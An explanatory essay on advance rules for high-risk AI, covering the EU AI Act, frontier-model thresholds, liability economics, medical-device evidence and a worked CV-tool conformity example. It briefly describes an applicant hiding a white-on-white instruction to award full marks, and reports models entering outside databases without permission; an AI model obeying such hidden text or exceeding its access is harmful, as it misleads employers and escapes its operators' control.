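# Rules before release: requirements and enforcement powers for high-risk AI

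## What are advance rules for AI, and which systems count as high-risk?

Advance rules for artificial intelligence are legal duties that a company must meet before it develops, sells or uses an AI system, whether or not the system has harmed anyone. Lawyers also call them *ex ante* rules. Carmakers in Europe face a similar rule and must get official approval for a new model before selling it. Liability, or *ex post* responsibility, is by contrast a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. For example, a driver who knocks down a neighbour's wall owes the neighbour the cost of the repair, and a court usually decides if they disagree.

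Advance rules can be broken without anyone being harmed. A carmaker that sells an unapproved model breaks the law even if every car runs perfectly, whereas a careless driver who hits nothing owes no compensation under liability law. Many dangerous things are subject to both kinds of law. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses knives as an example: airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, surgeons need a licence, and anyone who injures another person with a knife can be taken to court.

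With AI, the duties can fall on the developer, which builds the system or model (EU law calls it the "provider"), and on the deployer, which uses it. The deployer may be a hospital, a bank or an employer with no AI expertise of its own.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In debates about AI law, "high-risk" sometimes refers to a sensitive use of AI and sometimes to a very powerful model, and the two are largely unrelated.

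The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, goes by use. Germany's network regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, describes two routes into the category. One runs through product safety: an AI system counts if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and existing law already demands an outside assessment before sale. The laws in question cover toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among other goods. The other route is a list. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* names eight areas:

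- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Within each area, the annex lists specific purposes. Systems that rank emergency calls count as high-risk. So does software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud or only confirms a person's identity, such as face unlock on a phone. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview adds everyday examples, such as CV-sorting software and exam scoring. It also places the high-risk category on a four-level scale, below nine banned practices such as social scoring and above systems with lighter duties or none.

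In July 2026 the EU narrowed the product route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too much. Under the new wording, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

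These definitions of high-risk don't depend on how powerful the AI is. Under the EU's definition, a simple program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even though a far more capable chatbot with no listed purpose may not be.

The other meaning concerns frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The worry with these models is catastrophe. Amodei (2023), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that within two or three years AI systems might supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. US state bills have since defined risks of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that all the US bills cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious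 crimes that an AI commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over AI. The bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at between 50 and 100 deaths, or about $1 billion in damage. European rules on these models also cover disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

Legislators have no simple way to measure a model's capability, so they usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the German firm DATUREX, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. US bills tend to set the threshold higher and often add a test of cost or revenue. Compute is a rough proxy because better methods can produce more capability with the same number of operations. The Act therefore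 lets the Commission change the threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

EU law classifies such models as posing "systemic risk", not as high-risk. Usage in Washington has been looser. In a hearing transcript from Tech Policy Press, a senator describes a plan to license companies "engaged in high risk AI development", a phrase that describes what a company builds more than where a customer uses it. It is clearer to use "high-risk AI system" only for the EU's legal category and "frontier model" for the rest.

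One product can fall under both headings. If a hospital sorts emergency patients with a tool built on a frontier model, the tool is a high-risk AI system and the model under it comes from a frontier developer. Neither set of rules can replace the other, because a list of sensitive uses doesn't cover a model that could help design a weapon, and a compute threshold would miss a small, biased CV sorter. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, treats frontier rules as a complement to rules on uses. It also warns that strict British rules could deny people in Britain the technology's benefits while doing little to lower the risk worldwide, which is the main reason for caution, at least for a middle power.

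### The stages at which a rule can apply

A model's life has four stages that matter to the law: training, internal deployment, release and use after release.

A model develops its abilities during training, when the developer runs enormous amounts of data through it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes increasingly strict duties for this stage. At first a developer would only notify the government of a planned training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plants already need such cases. At the strictest level, a regulator would have to approve the run before it began, as regulators now do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so the evidence has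 to consist largely of forecasts, security arrangements and plans for later tests. In 2023 Amodei proposed testing at regular checkpoints during training to catch a dangerous ability before it developed too far.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, often to write code or research the next model. A rule that applies only on release doesn't cover this period, when thieves can already steal the model and the model can already act on the company's own computers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) name one such risk that the state has yet to address: AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

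Regulators have traditionally controlled products at release, because that is when products reach the public. The EU's main duties for high-risk applications apply when a developer places a system on the market or puts it into service. Proposals to license frontier models mostly focus on release too.

What happens after release matters more for AI than for most products because customers keep finding new uses for it. Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant that installs a general-purpose model for the seemingly harmless task of taking orders. Someone then lets the model answer questions about allergens, where a wrong answer could kill a customer. Rules for the period after release can require monitoring, corrections and prompt reports of serious incidents. CSIS found deadlines for these reports as short as 72 hours, in New York's RAISE Act. It also matters whom a rule binds, since the model's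 developer may never have heard of the restaurant, and the restaurant had no part in training the model.

### Three forms a rule can take

At any stage, a legislature has to decide how specific to make its rules. It can require a company to take a particular step, achieve a particular result, or run a sound process of its own.

A prescribed measure is an order to take a particular step. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS counts this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave it out. An inspector can check a prescribed measure fairly easily, but Coglianese and Crum think the approach suits general-purpose AI poorly. Regulators would have to foresee uses that surprise even the developers,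 and models differ so much in design, data and training that no single set of measures suits them all. This objection is strong against rules on how to build an algorithm, but weaker against requirements for a shutdown switch or a lock on the server room, which do not depend on the model's design.

Performance standards set a required result and let the company choose the method. A regulator might require that software for reading scans miss no more than a stated share of tumours. This works where people can define and measure failure. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways for one score to cover, and a firm can learn to do well on the test without making the product much safer. Amodei's 2023 proposal was a narrower performance standard. New models would have to pass set tests before release, with priority for tests of misuse in biology, cybersecurity and radiological materials.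 Naming a few hazards in advance avoids part of the problem, but the proposal still needs tests that people can trust, and Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

The third option is a duty to manage risk by a documented process, which scholars call management-based regulation. The company must look for risks in its own product, choose procedures to control them, write the procedures down, follow them and revise them as it learns. A regulator or outside auditor then checks both the plan and the practice. Coglianese and Lazer set out the idea in 2003 in *Management-Based Regulation*, drawing on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The leading AI example is California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Singer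 and colleagues sum up the logic as "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design the safeguards and give public bodies the means to check their claims.

Coglianese and Crum call this arguably the only strategy equipped for general-purpose AI. Their case rests on reasoning and on the record of other industries, not on results from AI companies. It has an obvious soft spot too. When a company writes its own plan, it can write an undemanding one and then follow it to the letter. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that firms' efforts may slacken once regulators stop paying attention. Much therefore depends on the authorities that do the checking, and four kinds matter most in Europe and the United States:

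- The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- National market surveillance authorities police AI applications in each EU country, as they do other products on sale.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the federal government under agreements with their developers.
- US state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue developers that break state laws such as SB 53.

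### From licensing to Mythos

In 2023 some of the loudest calls for advance rules came from AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke those licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In July Amodei acknowledged in his testimony that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Tech Policy Press reported that a witness at another hearing asked for licences for advanced models and an independent agency. Professor Hartzog, on the same panel, described softer approaches, such as encouraging transparency, as "vital but only half measures". Congress did not create a licensing system.

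The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on uses of AI. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Much of the Act now applies, but the duties for high-risk systems do not, because the technical standards and national bodies they depend on were not ready in time. The July 2026 amendments postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Enforcement on general-purpose models is further along, and by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

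Meanwhile, the mood in the United States had changed. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier plea for licences with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The Trump administration set out to remove rules it thought burdensome, and in December 2025 it ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept legislating anyway, but with lighter bills. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved a similar bill in 2026. CSIS sees a sorting process in which the heaviest proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

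Then in April 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to a new model, Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The administration, though hostile to AI rules, began to consider a government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But the executive order issued in June was voluntary, and companies may choose whether to give the government early access to their models. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the government went much further in a single case, using export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

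Three questions now recur in the disputes in Brussels, Washington and the state capitals. What must a developer show before it trains a powerful model, uses it internally or sells a high-risk system? What can a regulator do when the developer fails to show it? Does a developer gain or lose business by doing careful safety work?

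## Why not wait for harm and rely on lawsuits?

Governments could let AI companies release what they like and make them pay when someone suffers harm. Much of everyday life works this way. When people cut down a tree in their garden, the threat of a lawsuit from a neighbor makes most of them careful, and relying on that threat costs far less than running a permit system. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) contrasts this case with air pollution, where well-designed rules cost less than letting everyone who breathes the air sue the polluters.

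Whether AI is more like the tree or the smoke depends on the harm in question. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out the standard way to decide. Four things matter:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

### Shavell's four factors applied to AI

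A company usually understands its product better than any official does, and this mostly favours liability. If it expects to pay for its accidents, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. A regulator without that understanding tends to set one standard for everybody. Kolstad and colleagues describe a companion model by Shavell in which a uniform standard is too strict for firms whose accidents would be small and too lax for firms whose accidents would be large. The knowledge gap is wide in AI because developers keep the training data, test results and incident records in-house.

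The threat of lawsuits can only lead a company to act on what it knows, and developers of frontier models often discover what a model can do after they have trained it. The government knows more than developers about a few subjects. For example, a developer can't easily judge how much its model would help someone build a biological weapon when part of the relevant research is secret.

A company's chance of escaping a lawsuit varies greatly with the kind of harm its AI causes. A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may have a record of the whole conversation, which is better evidence than most accident victims have. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. Even if she does, her loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, although the same program may have rejected thousands of others. After a terrorist attack, the victims would have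 to show that a particular model gave the attackers help they could not have found elsewhere. Each of these obstacles reduces the damages a careless company can expect to pay, and so weakens its incentive to take care.

For ordinary software, liability costs less to run than approval before release. Lawsuits also cost money, and Shavell, in a later survey of accident law, counts lawyers' fees, the disputing parties' time and the upkeep of the courts. But those costs arise only when somebody sues, whereas an approval system has to examine harmless products along with dangerous ones. This is a serious objection to reviewing all of the many thousands of AI applications on sale. The objection is much weaker for frontier models, because few companies can afford to train them and a small expert staff could supervise those companies.

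Lawsuits may be enough to control most of the risk from a faulty product with an identifiable victim and a solvent maker. Their main weakness differs between the two kinds of AI system that people call high-risk. With hiring and credit software, victims don't notice the harm or don't sue, even though the company could easily pay. With a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, the main problem is whether the developer could pay. Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows this pattern, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

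### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is 0.1% of $200 billion, or $200 million a year. But the developer has only $20 billion to pay for the harm. If the disaster happens, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $180 billion. The developer's expected loss is therefore 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year.

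Now suppose that a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the risk.

| Per year | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $200 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $100 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
| Net result | $50 million gain | $40 million loss |

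The precaution is worth much more to society than it costs, but the developer would lose money by taking it. Even well-meaning managers who know the exact risk and expect to lose every lawsuit might still refuse it, because leaving it out saves money.

With these numbers, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $100 billion at stake. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the developer would need $200 billion at stake, enough to cover the entire harm. Larger damages awards don't help, because a court can't collect more than a company has. The developer's fear for its reputation adds little in a disaster of this size, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

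Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year, falling to $100 million once the insurer saw the precaution in place, so the developer would have good reason to spend the $50 million. But the insurer would have to be able to pay $200 billion itself and estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If it required particular tests before issuing the policy, it would in practice be imposing its own advance rule.

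Money also can't fully compensate people for death or grave injury, even when the company is rich. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines cases where potential victims can partly control their exposure to a danger. It finds that when compensation is incomplete, liability for carelessness is not efficient on its own, and that the best policy may combine it with safety rules.

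The result depends on the figures in the table, which are invented. A company with $20 billion has a strong incentive to prevent a $1 billion harm if its victims can sue successfully. The inability to pay is therefore an argument for advance rules on catastrophic risk, but a poor one for regulating every chatbot.

### Why use both?

Economists long treated rules and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever cost less to run, even though governments often combine them. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) showed why using both can work better than liability alone.

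Their explanation leaves out bankruptcy and relies on negligence, the legal rule under which a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. The problem is that the company has to choose its level of care before it hears the court's opinion.

In the 1987 model, *x* is the company's level of care, C(*x*) is the cost of that care, and A(*x*) is the expected cost of accidents, which falls as care rises. The best level of care for society minimises C(*x*) + A(*x*). The company pays for accidents only if a court finds it negligent, which happens with probability R(*x*), so it minimises C(*x*) + R(*x*)A(*x*) instead.

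Taking more care helps the company in two ways. It prevents accidents, though the company counts only the share it expects to pay for. It also improves the company's chance of winning in court, a private benefit beyond preventing accidents. The company may take too little care or too much, depending on which effect is larger.

Suppose accidents would cost $40 million on average, and a company thinks a court might require anywhere from $10 million to $110 million in safety spending. Each extra million it spends reduces its chance of losing in court by one percentage point. That is worth only $0.4 million, so the prospect of winning in court gives the company little reason to spend more. If it knew the requirement was between $55 million and $65 million, an extra million within that range would reduce its chance of losing by ten points and be worth $4 million. Kolstad and colleagues prove more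 generally that companies take too little care when the legal standard is uncertain enough, and slightly too much when it is nearly certain. They gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with a very uncertain standard. The standard for AI is at least as uncertain, since courts have decided few cases about what a careful developer does.

A minimum rule reduces the uncertainty. If the law in the example required at least $40 million of safety spending, the company could rule out the lower part of the range, and each extra million dollars would then add about 1.4 points instead of one. So the rule also encourages the company to spend more than the minimum.

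Kolstad and colleagues concluded from this that when liability also applies, the regulator should set the minimum below the level of care that would be best for society and let the fear of lawsuits supply the rest. They called this conclusion startling. A stricter minimum would push companies into wasteful precautions. The same would happen if companies were already too careful before the rule. The result assumes that everyone knows the rule and that the regulator always enforces it.

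It also stops applying when no lawsuit could succeed. In that case, they write, only the rule can prevent the harm, so the regulator should set it at the full level. They suggest that this may happen with a harm so new that its victims and consequences are unclear, but which people suspect of being catastrophic. For AI, this suggests a modest minimum for products whose victims can sue, and a stricter one for disasters that no lawsuit could compensate for.

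### What medicine shows about the cost of approval

The theory does not show how much advance rules cost in practice. The best evidence comes from medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has changed its approval rules several times and economists have measured the effects.

Before 1962, manufacturers had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year Congress also required them to prove that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained. He statistically modeled drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He then projected the model forward, and it predicted about 41 drugs with new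 active ingredients a year, but the actual number was about 16.

Having fewer new drugs might still have helped patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon a useless drug, so he compared sales one year and four years after launch. New drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets at both points, which suggested that doctors had not been misled on a large scale. He estimated that $0.4 million was wasted on ineffective new drugs in their first year, compared with $43 million of benefit from new drugs as a whole. He put the 1962 law's net loss to patients at roughly $330–400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

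Peltzman described these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they rest on the assumption that four years of use reveal whether a drug works. His article also leaves out the law's effect on safety, and safety is the main purpose of most AI rules. The study is most useful as a warning about prior approval, which forbids release until an authority permits it. Such a system can keep good products from people who never find out what they missed. The study is less relevant to a duty to publish a safety plan, and it doesn't cover disasters that buyers and sellers would get no chance to learn from.

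Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) argue in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* that calculations of this kind miss a benefit. In their model, neither the company nor the regulator knows exactly how good a new product is. The company can run up to two public experiments before it applies for approval, and the regulator demands higher quality than the company would. Because the regulator can reject the product, the company experiments more than it would in a free market. Buyers then know more about the products that reach them, so they buy more and switch more readily to better ones. These effects can occur even if approval hardly improves the products.

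Hospitals and banks that can't test a model themselves might well value such information. But this is a theory without data. Carpenter and colleagues do not count all the costs of approval, and they assume that the experiments are unbiased and that the company can't foresee the results. AI tests don't yet deserve that much trust. Higher sales also don't help people who are harmed by a product they never bought.

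The richest data come from medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Class III, the strictest, generally requires clinical evidence and costs a firm about $75 million on average. Class II usually requires the maker to show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, and costs about $24 million. Class I mostly requires registration. Rogers followed 12 types that moved from Class III to II and 56 that moved from Class II to I, and compared each with similar types that had not moved.

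After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140–315%, with small firms and newcomers gaining most. Serious accidents did not change consistently, although Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Fiedler described the accident results for these devices as mixed and somewhat noisy.

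More surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I, prices of procedures that used them fell by 32%, and hospitalisations fell by 61–71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. His main explanation is that manufacturers lost the legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, so they had more to fear from lawsuits by injured patients. Large firms improved safety more than small firms, which could escape big claims through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost this defence, and safety did not change.

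This is good evidence that lawsuits can make products safer, but that they work poorly against firms that can't pay. It is weaker evidence for lifting controls on frontier models. The FDA eased rules for devices it considered less risky, many of which had been in use for decades. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making accident reports more severe once the type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the age is 63. Those ages don't transfer directly to software, but today's frontier models are far younger and developers are still discovering how they fail. The findings support relaxing rules as experience accumulates more than they support having no rules at the start.

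### Is it too early to write good rules?

Opponents of early rules can accept all this and still say that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

The worry about acting too soon is justified, as the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems show. Regulators can also be slow to relax their rules. According to Rogers, the FDA took nearly a decade to ease its rules on soft contact lenses, largely because it depended on manufacturers' confidential data.

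But waiting has the same weakness, because it doesn't reliably produce the missing knowledge. Developers have little reason to publish bad test results, and lawsuits reveal documents only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Singer and colleagues therefore defend first rules meant mainly to generate evidence, such as California's SB 53. If companies must disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, legislators can base the next law on what they learn. Such a rule is easy to correct if it is badly designed, and it doesn't require officials to know the right safeguards in advance.

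The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023, when most of the feared harms were hypothetical. Singer and colleagues point out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. These incidents justify compulsory reporting and testing, but they don't show exactly which safeguards a regulator should require. A law that mainly collects evidence also can't cope with a danger whose first clear sign is a catastrophe, so the case for stricter rules on such a danger has to rest on tests and near misses.

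### The 2026 fights over liability

While legislators argued about advance rules, some AI companies were trying to limit their liability after a disaster. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that the shield covered attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer would keep the shield as long as it had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no measure to enforce the plan.

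OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require published plans for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis it would be very hard to prove intent in an AI case. Experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

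*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes a respectable argument for some kind of shield from liability. Courts make mistakes, and if a careful company can still lose a ruinous case, it may give up a useful activity. The paper concludes that obeying a safety standard should sometimes replace liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

That bargain makes sense only if the standard makes the product safer. Under SB 3444, a developer could have written its own plan, and nobody would have enforced it. The expected bill for the developer in the earlier example would have fallen from $20 million a year to nothing, unless a court found it reckless. That would have removed the last $10 million of its financial incentive to take the precaution. Rogers's evidence on devices also supports this, since safety improved when manufacturers lost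 a legal defence.

By contrast, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Easier lawsuits could help the rejected job applicant a good deal. The victims of the $200 billion disaster would win their cases sooner, but they would still have only $20 billion to share.

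## What must a high-risk application show before it goes on sale?

The threat of lawsuits does little to keep hiring software fair. The EU AI Act instead requires the developer to test and document a high-risk AI system before selling it. These duties don't apply yet, so the procedure below has no track record.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the route to market:

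1. The developer works out whether the system is high-risk (Article 6).
2. It builds, tests and documents the system to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.
3. It carries out a conformity assessment, or has an outside body do so (Article 43).
4. It signs a declaration, registers the system if the system is on the Annex III list, and adds the CE marking that European law already requires on toys and many other products (Articles 47 to 49).

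In a hypothetical example, a small company has developed a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. A supermarket chain wants to buy it.

### Is the CV tool high-risk?

Annex III lists AI systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which covers the CV tool. A listed system is still exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, as the CV tool does.

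In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the high-risk examples. It adds that the rules protect freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

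Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. The guidelines also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026.

The supermarket could accidentally take on the developer's duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the system's developer. This could happen if the supermarket had its staff rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of buying the CV tool. A company also counts as the developer if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk product.

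### What must the developer test and record?

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that continues for as long as the product is in use. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse. It must try to remove each risk through design. Where it can't, it must add safeguards and tell customers about the risk that remains. The developer of the CV tool would have to consider that it might score women lower than equally qualified men, and that busy recruiters might follow its ranking without reading any CVs.

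Under Article 10, the data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them. For example, if recruiters used to pass over women who had taken time out to raise children, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same.

The developer must test the system before sale, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance by the developer. The Act doesn't specify either. All the figures in the following example are invented.

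The developer asks experienced recruiters to judge a set of old applications, and they identify 1,000 qualified applicants, 600 men and 400 women. The developer then counts how many of these applicants the tool leaves off the shortlist. It has decided beforehand that the tool may miss at most 10% of qualified applicants, and that the miss rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

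| Invented test results | Limit | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men missed | none set | 36 of 600 (6%) | 42 of 600 (7%) |
| Qualified women missed | none set | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All qualified applicants missed | 10% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Gap between women and men | 5 points | 9 points | 3 points |

The first version passes on overall accuracy but fails on the gap. The developer looks at the women the tool missed and finds that many had spent a year or more out of work, and that the tool counts such breaks against applicants. It removes the length of career breaks from the model's inputs, adds more examples of good employees who had taken one, and retrains the model. It then tests the new version on fresh applications, because it had already studied the old ones while making the correction. The new version passes both tests, although it misses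 slightly more men.

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about –0.6 to 6.6 points, so the true gap could still be above the limit. If the rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 3,200 qualified applicants to rule that out with the same confidence. The Act lets the developer decide how much certainty is enough.

It also leaves open how large a gap is tolerable. Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" and does not define acceptable. If the developer had chosen a limit of 10 points, the first version would have passed. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

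Some of this vagueness is justified, because the same articles apply to exam scoring and to software that ranks emergency calls, and no single error rate would make sense for both. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. But a standard can specify how to measure a gap between men and women without settling how large a gap society should accept, which is as much a political question as a technical one. Even if a tool's limit allows a large gap, EU discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant could sue, but only if she learned of the bias.

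Testing for ethnic bias is harder, since most CVs don't state ethnicity and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the rules on using sensitive data for this purpose. A developer may use such data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't work. It must control who sees the sensitive data, keep them from other organisations and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Since July 2026 employers and other deployers may run such tests too, but the new article doesn't oblige them to.

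Article 15 also covers attacks on the system, so the developer has to guard against inputs designed to make the model produce errors. For instance, an applicant might hide an instruction to award full marks by typing it in white on a white background, where the software would read it but a person wouldn't see it.

The developer must record the results of this work in a technical file and keep it for ten years after the product goes on the market. The file describes the tool's purpose and design, where the training data came from, why the chosen measures are suitable, and how the developer will monitor the tool after sale. It must contain all test reports, dated and signed, including those for both the failed test and the successful one. Small companies may use a simplified form.

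The tool must also log its operation automatically. Developers and employers have to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum looks short for hiring, because the logs may no longer exist if an applicant begins to suspect discrimination a year later.

Finally, the developer must give the employer written instructions that state how accurate the tool is, when it is likely to go wrong and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The developer must also design the tool so that a person can understand its scores, overrule them and switch it off. The Act mentions automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily.

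### Who checks the developer's work?

The developer of the CV tool checks its own work, with no outside body involved, under a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its documentation with the legal requirements, and makes sure the documentation matches how it built the tool. It then signs a declaration of conformity "under the sole responsibility of the provider" and enters the tool in an EU database.

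The database entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of how it works, and the instructions for use. An applicant could therefore look up the accuracy the developer claims, but she couldn't see the technical documentation or the signed test reports.

Developers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics (which includes remote face recognition), the assessment may involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has approved. The same applies to many regulated products.

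| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the other Annex III areas outside biometrics | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or the developer has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

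When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that adding a high-risk AI system to a product doesn't automatically make an outside assessment compulsory. If the law on that product lets manufacturers rely on official standards, they may continue to do so, provided they also apply standards that cover the AI Act's requirements.

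An outside assessment is much more demanding than internal control. A notified body can examine the full training and test data, order more tests and run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. If the training data fall short, it refuses the certificate and the developer has to retrain the model. It also carries out periodic audits, and its certificates expire after at most five years for products and four for Annex III systems. A notified body assessing the CV tool could have asked why the developer thought 400 women were enough.

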